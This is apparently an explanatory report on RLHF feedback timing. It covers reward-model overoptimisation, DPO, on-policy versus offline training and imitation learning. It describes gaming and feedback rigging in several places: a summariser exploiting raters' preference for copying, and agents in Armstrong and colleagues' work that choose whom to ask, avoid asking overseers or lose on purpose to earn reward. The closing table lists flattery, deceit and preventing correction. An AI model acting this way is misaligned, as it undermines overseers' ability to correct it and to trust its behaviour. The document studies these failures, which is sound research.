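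Ziegler and colleagues found the continuous loop hard to run. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. The team often had to switch back to one-shot data to find the bug. By the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, the team might already have trained the reward model on that rater's choices. The company also mixed in test questions with known answers, taken from the starting model's outputs. As the policy's writing changed, raters could in principle start to tell these from the other questions.

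The summariser learned to copy, and nobody noticed this until too late. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, but the instructions did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters used copying as a shortcut for judging summaries, and say that online collection made this harder to catch. Collecting new judgments during training kept the reward model up to date with the policy, but raters also kept rewarding copying.

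The team concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right middle ground, partly because each round can last long enough for someone to inspect the labels before they affect training. They cite a 2016 dialogue project led by Jiwei Li that reached a similar conclusion after finding in simulation that online and batched training performed about equally well.

### How long a frozen reward model stays useful

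When human judgments are collected in batches, developers need to know how far the policy can safely move between them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models were trained on those labels, and policies were trained against the smaller models. The researchers could then compare each policy's score from the smaller model with its score from the gold model.

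They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs how fast training helps at first, and $\beta$ governs how fast the reward model's errors offset those gains. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. For best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the curve is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ and peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

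With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the reinforcement learning curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | KL | Gold score | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 5 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 8.96 | 80 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 | 0% |

With rows at half, one, two and $e$ times the peak distance, the last column is the same for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Stopping at half the peak distance loses 15% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the peak distance loses 39%. If the curve holds, uncertainty about the peak is a reason to stop early.

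The reward model's score can't be used to detect the peak, because it keeps rising afterward. KL helps only within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar result, so a safe limit for one is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. They also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that a team might be able to locate the peak on a smaller model, though the evidence comes from only two sizes.

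The direct way to test whether a policy has become worse is to have raters compare its current outputs with those of an earlier saved version. Ziegler and colleagues collected such comparisons with the starting model throughout training and reused them as training data. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 comparisons, which is too wide to detect a small decline, and about five with 400.

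The same curve appears to describe methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted win rates judged by GPT-4, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. These methods therefore still need checking.

### What another round is worth

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate how much it helps to collect judgments in rounds. If a team divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example, the predicted score over a distance of 8.96 is 1.10 with one round, 3.59 with two, 6.07 with four and 8.56 with eight. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 2.49, so the second round adds 2.49 and the ninth only 0.42.

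These figures are probably too generous. The formula assumes that every round has an equally good reward model and that distances add up from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Equally good reward models may also need more labels in total, so a team can't use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed budget. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so a team that discarded its old labels each round would gain little from batches of 500.

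Extra rounds would not have helped with the copied summaries either. The gold model is right by definition in this setup, so the curve leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what the developer wants. Extra rounds also do not change the $\alpha$ term, so the loss from selecting outputs whose scores are high partly by luck remains.

A team could instead spend more on the first collection, but the returns fall quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted divergence $K$. In their model it grows roughly as

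$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

A larger $K$ is wasted or harmful once it exceeds about $\log M$. Going from 10,000 to 60,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ by only 1.8, and the square root by about 9%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the judge, and the formula fitted well. (In some settings $\log M$ without the square root fitted equally well, but the returns diminish either way.)

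The theorem by Aouad and colleagues shows that more labels of the same kind soon stop helping, so a larger one-shot collection may add little. It doesn't show that spending the same money on a later batch would help more, because it assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose later pairs, as a second round would. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Batches at Meta and Anthropic

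By the early 2020s, large developers had mostly settled on collecting human judgments in batches. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, averaging roughly 100,000 each. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons on outputs from the latest model.

Developers who collect judgments in rounds also have to guard against the model losing old skills as they correct new faults, a problem that a single collection avoids. For a while, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before it, and the third became worse at writing rhymes. The team fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions.

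*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant using what it called iterated online RLHF. Crowdworkers talked to several versions of the assistant at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training, which gave them a wider range of behaviour to compare. They preferred the iterated model to an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset, but the iterated model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. A further comparison also favoured the policy trained on a mixture that included data from the later rounds.

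*RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites both projects as showing that repeated collection can significantly improve a model, but notes that outsiders can't fully examine their data and training details. It attributes the benefit to wider exploration of possible answers and fewer outputs outside the reward model's training data. Neither company ran a controlled study of collection intervals. Llama 2's successive versions differed in data, reward models and, toward the end, training algorithm, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from collecting every week instead of every month.

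Other researchers also left open how often to collect human judgments. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of deployment, feedback and retraining for agents asked to build towers in a virtual world. The first round alone used 55,000 episodes. The paper calls for more research on how best to interleave training with human interaction.

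### Written feedback from a scarce expert

Developers now want judgments on outputs that can be long and hard to assess. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies cases where an expert could judge any single output well but has time for only a few. It uses a form of batched feedback in which the expert gives written reasons as well as a score, and an inexpensive reward model guides training between rounds.

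Both experiments used a language model in place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert for Qwen3-8B, a small model learning to write 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was learning to plan experiments in alignment research. In each case, the reward model began as a copy of the policy model, instructed to grade. The setup imitates a person supervising a system with help from a weaker grader.

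To find the best achievable result, Ye and Benton had the expert grade every sample, on the order of 100,000 in total. The expert's average score rose by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. They report the results of other methods as a percentage of that gain. Training with the uncorrected weak grader recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

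Ye and Benton's first method corrects the reward model by rewriting its instructions, for example with a rubric based on ten expert critiques. The policy trains for 50 steps, and the expert then grades about 100 new outputs. Training continues unless the policy's scores have fallen by more than one standard deviation, in which case the team collects more feedback and revises the instructions. They stop training at that point because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

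For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct expert grading. Most of those samples were used to detect over-optimisation and to choose between sets of instructions. Performance barely improved after the first correction. For research plans, it also recovered about 35%, which is no better than the uncorrected grader. Detecting over-optimisation accurately is of limited use if the team has no good way to correct it.

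The second method retrains the reward model on the expert's written assessments. It does this at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the model to fail, because these reward models held up better.

| Task | Initial expert samples | Training steps between updates | New samples per update | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
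| Stories | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Research plans | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

According to Ye and Benton, the story run with the fewest expert samples used up to 20 times fewer than direct grading, and training on research plans reached the full gain with ten times fewer. They attribute the shortfall in the story runs with fewer expert samples mainly to unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might prevent.

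The form of the feedback mattered as much as its timing. When the reward model for stories was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the most expensive run, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. When it was trained on the expert's written comments without the scores, it did as well as with both. A team that asks only for ratings may therefore need to collect feedback several times as often as one that asks for written comments.

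With the rewritten instructions, it made no difference whether the expert saw random outputs, those on which the reward model was least consistent, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Christiano and colleagues had also found that asking about the clips on which their reward models disagreed sometimes made performance worse. These results weaken Ziegler and colleagues' argument that batches have the advantage of letting researchers select informative examples.

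Ye and Benton's study is the best recent evidence that a modest amount of later feedback can keep a reward model useful, but they ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. They mainly compared their approach with direct expert grading and with an uncorrected grader, so some of the reduction in expert work may come from using written feedback, and would also appear if the expert gave all of it at the start. A Claude model is also available at any hour and doesn't get tired, unlike a human expert, though its repeated scores for the same story varied by four or five points.

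Real experts would still need a lot of time. If reading and criticising a story takes ten minutes, 1,500 samples take 250 hours, or a little over three eight-hour days for ten people. The initial 3,000 would take twice as long. A company could do this every few weeks, but hardly every few hundred training steps if those steps take an afternoon.

### Retraining on live use

Developers can collect judgments more often after releasing a product, because users react to its outputs anyway. The developers of Cursor, a code editor, retrain its completion model on live signals from users. With enough traffic, the time between rounds of feedback depends less on the supply of judgments than on how quickly the developer can train, test and release another version.

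Signals from users are plentiful but narrow. A programmer who accepts a suggested line may not have run it yet, and users may reward an assistant for flattering them. A high acceptance rate means that people took the suggestions, but somebody still has to examine a sample to see whether they should have.

Fast feedback loops can also go wrong before anyone notices. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Their instructions told raters to give low scores to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that kind of text, and wrote it fluently. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

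### Choosing an interval

For the summarising company, collecting judgments once is reasonable if it wants to change the tone of its summaries, a few thousand labels are enough, and the policy stays close to the starting model. The labelled examples should already contain the successes and failures that matter. The company should still hold back a few hundred comparisons to test the finished policy.

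Collecting judgments in batches suits most larger changes, such as teaching the policy to write in its own words instead of copying. The company should set the interval between batches by how much the policy changes, since a week may include a lot of training or none. It could use the first batch to find roughly where raters stop preferring newer versions, and collect the next batch well before that point. Each batch should be big enough to change the reward model and collected slowly enough for someone to read the labels. If experts are scarce, the company should ask them for written reasons, which may allow longer gaps between batches.

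A continuous loop is worth its extra complexity when the policy soon behaves in ways that no earlier example showed, as in Pong, and when judgments are quick, cheap and close to what the company wants. It also needs saved versions to return to and a way for raters to halt training. Without these, a company that updates its model every hour can spread a mistake to all its users before the next morning's review.

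## How much of the gain needs new human judgments

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, both arms trained the policy on its own new outputs, but only one also collected new human labels during training. In many later papers that report an advantage for "online" training, the online arm uses a frozen reward model to score the policy's latest outputs instead of collecting new human labels. If the advantage comes only from training on the policy's latest outputs, a developer can get it with one-shot feedback.

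In this literature, training is offline when the policy learns only from a stored set of outputs and on-policy when it learns from outputs it has just generated.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the usual RLHF goal of a high reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best by this goal is

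$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

As before, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. The policy can therefore serve as its own reward model, and developers can train it on the comparisons directly. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

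$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a rater preferred summary A to summary B, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.693. Training then makes A twice as likely and B half as likely. The logarithms are now 0.693 and −0.693, and their difference, multiplied by 0.1, is 0.139. The policy's implied probability that a person prefers A is 53.5%, and the loss has dropped to 0.626. For that probability to reach 73%, the odds of A against B would have to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Making each word of a 50-word summary only 22% more likely would be enough.

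However, the loss depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to B's. If training halves A's probability and divides B's by eight, the loss is again 0.626. The lost probability goes to other summaries, which nobody has compared.

In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on summarising, dialogue and sentiment control. On that evidence, on-policy sampling seemed to add computation without improving results.

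### The same comparisons with fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using four public datasets of summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and general chat. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a large "golden" model replaced human judges and labelled every stored pair of answers. In the offline arm, the policy learned directly from those pairs. In the on-policy arm, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs, then judged new pairs that the policy generated during training. Both arms used the same loss, a close relative of DPO.

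On-policy training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its best policies also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, clearly for summaries and helpfulness and narrowly for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline arm is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues searched for good settings only in that arm. The on-policy arm used no extra training labels from the golden model, which stands in for people, so none of the gain required new judgments.

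They then tested whether the gain came only from on-policy training covering a wider variety of answers. They saved everything the on-policy run had produced, shuffled it and gave it to an offline learner. In the original order, this data reproduces the on-policy run exactly. In random order, it was little better than the ordinary stored pairs, except on the chat dataset, where it came close to on-policy training. Slight shuffling did no harm. An example seems to help most if it arrives when the policy is likely to write something similar.

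Tang and colleagues also built a dataset of answers from the finished on-policy model, which were far better than the stored ones, and had the golden model label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs in which at least one answer came from the starting model were more useful.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether offline policies were bad at ranking answers. A policy trained this way can rank two answers by how much more likely each has become since training began. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The on-policy ones scored slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy was barely related to win rate. As the DPO example shows, a policy can learn to rank A above B while making both unlikely. The probability of the chosen answers did fall during training, most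 steeply for the offline policies.

Changing the loss gave a more mixed result. When the policy was trained only to imitate the better answer in each pair, on-policy training kept its advantage except on chat, but the shuffled data now worked about as well as fresh samples. Variety therefore explains more of the gap for some losses than for others. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the gap would eventually close.

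Even with fresh samples, the preference model made more mistakes as the policy moved away from the stored pairs, and over-optimisation occurred with both kinds of training.

### Which answers the stored data covers

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trace part of the gap to coverage, which is how well the stored answers represent those that a trained policy might write. They take the stored answers to be samples from the starting model. Global coverage requires one constant that works for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$:

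$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

A policy could give all its probability to any one answer, so the starting model must write every possible answer with a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. If it writes a certain excellent summary once in a million attempts, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least a million. Local coverage applies the same condition only to policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most some limit $\kappa$. Its constant $C_\kappa$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be much smaller.

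Let $J$ be a policy's true expected reward minus its KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\delta$ the mean squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's answers. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\!\left(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}\right), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\!\left(C_{\kappa}\sqrt{\delta}\right)$$

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. The counterexample that shows this has three possible answers. For example, suppose the starting model writes summaries A and B half the time each and never writes C, and A and B are equally good. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ ends up with an implied reward that is 0.1 too low for both A and B. It still predicts comparisons between them perfectly, because the error is the same for both. But the policy now writes each of them with probability $0.5 \times e^{-1}$, or about 18%, and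 the other 63% of the time it writes C, which no rater has seen.

In on-policy training, the policy would write C, incur a very large KL penalty and move away from C. This works only if the learned reward is bounded, since an unlimited score for C could outweigh any penalty. Developers usually clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is reasonable. If every learned reward is between -1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference policy can't exceed 20.

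Song and colleagues used this result to improve DPO. Their method, HyPO, keeps the ordinary loss on stored pairs but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh outputs, which neither a person nor a reward model judges. With a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, HyPO raised the win rate according to GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still trailed PPO, but evidently some of the benefit of fresh samples comes without judging them.

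### When judging is easier than writing

Coverage probably explains only part of the gap. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found a gap between online and offline training even when both used the same method to stay close to a reference model. They also proved that RLHF and offline training produce the same policy under two ideal conditions: the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rankings, and training finds the best solution at every step.

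Swamy and colleagues trained summarisers with offline and on-policy DPO, using the same human comparisons for both. For the on-policy version, they drew 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on those comparisons, and applied DPO to the best and the worst. The on-policy version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the difference stayed about the same when they used only part of the human data. Adding a round of on-policy training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, so the comparisons must have contained useful information that had not been extracted in the first round.

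Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Checking whether each claim in a summary appears in the post, for instance, requires a shorter rule than choosing what to include and how to phrase it. A reward model can learn the shorter rule from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under it. Offline training has to find a good policy directly from the comparisons, which many bad policies also fit. This explanation is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that their preference models ranked answers more accurately than policies of the same size.

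Swamy and colleagues checked whether judging was simple here and found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size. The researchers then created two tasks on which judging should have no advantage. The first was to write two-word summaries, which is about as easy as judging them, and on-policy training added about one percentage point. The second scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a human-written reference. To apply that standard, a model must know the reference, and a model that knows the reference could write it out. On-policy training added nothing on this second task.

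These are good tests, because the explanation could have failed them. Another explanation, based on the amount of data, did fail, since nearly tripling the number of posts the policy summarized barely changed the result. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it. They expect a larger gap on tasks that need long planning but did not test any.

### Humanline's case for stored data

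A later method casts doubt on the need for fresh samples. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) claim that offline training can match on-policy training after two changes. The first is to compare the policy with a recent copy of itself, replaced every few steps or even at every step, instead of the fixed starting model used in ordinary DPO. The second is to clip the ratio between the policy's probability for each token (a word or part of one) and the copy's whenever it falls outside a set range, which is 0.22 to 4.48 in most experiments.

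Liu and colleagues derive this from prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge gambles, for example by giving too much weight to extreme outcomes. They argue that on-policy samples resemble what people think a model is likely to write, and that clipping imitates how people distort probabilities. Their argument depends on findings about bets with money also applying to text. They didn't measure how anyone perceives a model's outputs, so the method may work for some other reason.

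They tested it on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 comparing each answer with one from a fixed rival model. These are the win rates with DPO, in per cent:

| Policy and measure | Offline | Humanline, same stored data | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, adjusted for length | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, raw | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, adjusted for length | 56.6 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
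| Gemma 2 27B, raw | 45.2 | 61.4 | 74.2 |

The adjustment corrects for automated judges' tendency to favour long answers. With it, Humanline closes the gap, but in the raw figures the larger model is still 13 points short. Either way, Humanline recovers much of the advantage without fresh samples.

This works only with some stored data. The Gemma figures above come from answers that a smaller Gemma model wrote. With answers from a Llama model, the length-adjusted win rate was 56.3%, no better than ordinary offline training on the Gemma answers. Liu and colleagues found that stored answers are good enough if the starting model gives them a fairly high probability. This fits Song and colleagues' point about coverage and Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs close to the starting model work best.

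Sampling less often may be enough where sampling can't stop altogether. On math problems, with a small model and a program to check the answers, the Humanline version of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO reached the same accuracy of 59.3% while drawing new samples 64 times less often. The copy of the model had to be replaced less often here because replacing it at every step made training collapse.

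Humanline challenges the view that on-policy data is essential. It doesn't test whether people must keep giving judgments, because a reward model scored the answers in both arms of the instruction-following experiment.

### Correcting a learner that copies an expert

The classic argument for interaction involves new human answers. It comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act like an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains on a fixed set of the expert's demonstrations, so it is a form of one-shot feedback.

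Suppose a learner can lose at most one point on each of a task's $T$ steps, and picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert demonstrated. One wrong action may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example to follow and may keep losing points until the end. The learner has $T$ chances to make such a mistake and can lose up to $T$ points each time, so the worst-case loss can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$.

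DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) lets the learner act, asks the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, adds her answers to the training data, and repeats. The loss then grows only as $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the loss is 1 point, compared with 100 points under the earlier formula.

The figure of 100 is an upper limit, and a loose one. If the first mistake ruined that step and every later one, the expected loss would be

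$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

That is still a large loss for a learner that is right 99% of the time. The figure of 1 also depends on three conditions. The learner must reach the same low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, the expert must know what to do in those situations, and a single mistake must lose no more than about a point if the expert takes over afterwards. If one mistake can lose all 100 points, DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

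*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that much of this difference comes from how researchers had analysed cloning and which loss they had used. The paper studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to each of the expert's actions. Language models learn to predict text using the same loss.

Their bounds depend on the number of demonstrations $n$ and the number of candidate policies $|\Pi|$. With 1,000 demonstrations and about 22,000 candidates, $\log|\Pi|/n$ is 0.01, which plays the part of $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constant factors, a task of 100 steps gives:

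| Method | Bound | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | $T^2 \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | 100 |
| Cloning, logarithmic loss | $T \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | 1 |
| DAgger, a mistake costs at most 1 | $T \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | 1 |
| DAgger, a mistake can cost 100 | $T^2 \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | 100 |

The second row holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner applies one policy at every step, and the expert's policy is among the candidates. A longer demonstration then contains more examples of the same policy, so the learner's error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point in the task is about 0.01, and leaving it loses at most 100 points, so the expected loss is at most about 1. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require mistakes to be easy to repair.

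Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this bound in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task. The result for language generation was similar but less clear.

So the factor of 100 doesn't apply to all one-shot demonstrations, but the conditions for avoiding it are demanding. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return if the expert behaves randomly, as people partly do, unless mistakes are recoverable. An expert who acts on something the learner can't observe, such as a phone call from the customer, is following a policy that isn't among the candidates. Foster and colleagues think interaction probably does help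 in practice, and suggest it may help a learner explore or make do with a simpler policy.

It is unclear how far the argument for DAgger applies to language models. A driver who has drifted can steer back, but Swamy and colleagues point out that a model that can only add words has no obvious way to recover from a bad one. An expert's correction would help more if the model could revise its draft.

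### What a fixed judge cannot add

DAgger gets new information from the expert each time she answers. A reward model that no longer learns from people can't provide any, however many outputs it scores. Let $V$ be what the raters want, $D$ the comparisons they made, and $S$ everything that training later produces from those comparisons, including the reward model, its scores and the policy's fresh samples. If $S$ depends on $V$ only through $D$, then

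$$I(V; S) \le I(V; D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, which Swamy and colleagues use to show that sampling from the policy can't add information about human preferences. On-policy training can still produce gains, because the policy may at first use only a small part of the information in the comparisons.

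Consider again the rater who always picks the shorter summary but may really dislike padding. If the shorter summary in every stored pair also had less padding, a developer might consider the two readings equally likely. Suppose the policy now writes a long summary without padding and a short one with plenty. The reward model will score them according to whichever reading it learned, so even a million scores will leave the developer at 50% confidence in each reading. If the rater herself compares the two, and her choices follow her real preference nine times out of ten, a single answer gives the developer 90% confidence in the reading it supports.

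A reward model can still be right about cases that no rater has seen, because it usually starts as a copy of a language model, which may have learned from its training text that, for example, readers dislike padding. That knowledge also came from people, but from people in general, and only up to the date of the text. It can't show that a particular company's customers are unusual, or that their needs have changed since then.

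To measure what continuing human feedback adds, a developer should therefore keep the sampling the same and change only the judge, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A cheaper check is to have raters compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's latest outputs and see how often the frozen reward model agrees with them. If it agrees much less often than it did on pairs from the starting model, more sampling will not fix the reward model.

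## How continuing feedback can go wrong

Fresh human judgments can correct errors in a reward model that more sampling can't fix. But when a system learns from the people it is dealing with, its own actions can affect what it learns. A summariser's output can easily change what its next customer thinks, but it can't change labels that raters have already given. This is a reason to settle some things in advance, even in a project that otherwise relies on continuing feedback.

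| Failure | How it shows | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers which feedback it gets | It consults whoever is likely to approve, or stops asking | A rule, fixed in advance, for whose answers count |
| The system changes what people want | Ratings rise, but the same people would have objected beforehand | Limits on the kinds of influence it may use |
| The system earns approval by flattery or deceit | Users are happy and independent reviewers are not | Reviewers who see what users can't, with power to block a release |
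| The system prevents correction | It works around people who could stop it | Uncertainty about its goal, and controls it can't reach |
| People can't judge, or don't know what they want | Ratings miss serious faults or keep changing | Better tools for judging, and time to reconsider |
| Correction comes too late | Damage builds up between updates, or one error is permanent | Short intervals for small errors, prior approval for large ones |

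### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. Its main example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine, asks one parent which to choose, and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

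Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she just wants as much reward as possible, she will ask her mother. She learns nothing by asking, because she chose her goal when she chose which parent to ask.

Now suppose that she loses one point by asking her mother, whichever career is right. Asking her father would then score higher under either goal she might adopt, by 10 points to 9 if banking is right and by 1 to 0 if medicine is right. Yet she still asks her mother, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor.

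Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change which reward function it should expect to learn. Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, $\xi$ its initial beliefs about the environment, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

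$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. (The full definition also requires this from every point partway through a history.) A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that the environment $\mu$ alone settles how likely each reward function is, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which environment it is in:

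$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

What the child believes about her parents determines which kind of process she has:

| Belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says banker, he says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
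| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

With independent parents, the child can't improve her odds of hearing "banker". But whenever the parents disagree, her choice of parent decides her career. Armstrong and colleagues show how bad this can be with a game of chess. A coin decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. The chance that white is the rewarded colour is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still gains by reversing the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

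Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same best policy, as some uninfluenceable process over a rich enough set of environments. This offers limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may need strange goals. For the child with independent parents, one such process has her maximise $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$ when both parents would say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor reward functions, even though neither parent recommended that goal.

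Their other main result concerns choices that every candidate goal ranks below an available alternative, like paying to ask the mother. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice if it follows its best policy. Any riggable process leads the agent to make one under some relabelling of the reward functions. A riggable process may therefore be harmless with its present rewards, but its structure doesn't rule out such choices.

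In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues also found agents that avoided asking their parents. The agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but as long as it didn't ask, its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 on that mixed function and −0.1 on the doctor function. A customer's assistant could similarly consult her about everything except the shortcut she would forbid.

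One proposed remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the agent cannot change the goal it is meant to learn. Suppose someone will write a goal in an hour's time and put it in an envelope. An agent told to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains could write that goal itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if it were told to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. A summariser's goal could likewise be based on what customers would have wanted if the summariser had never been switched on.

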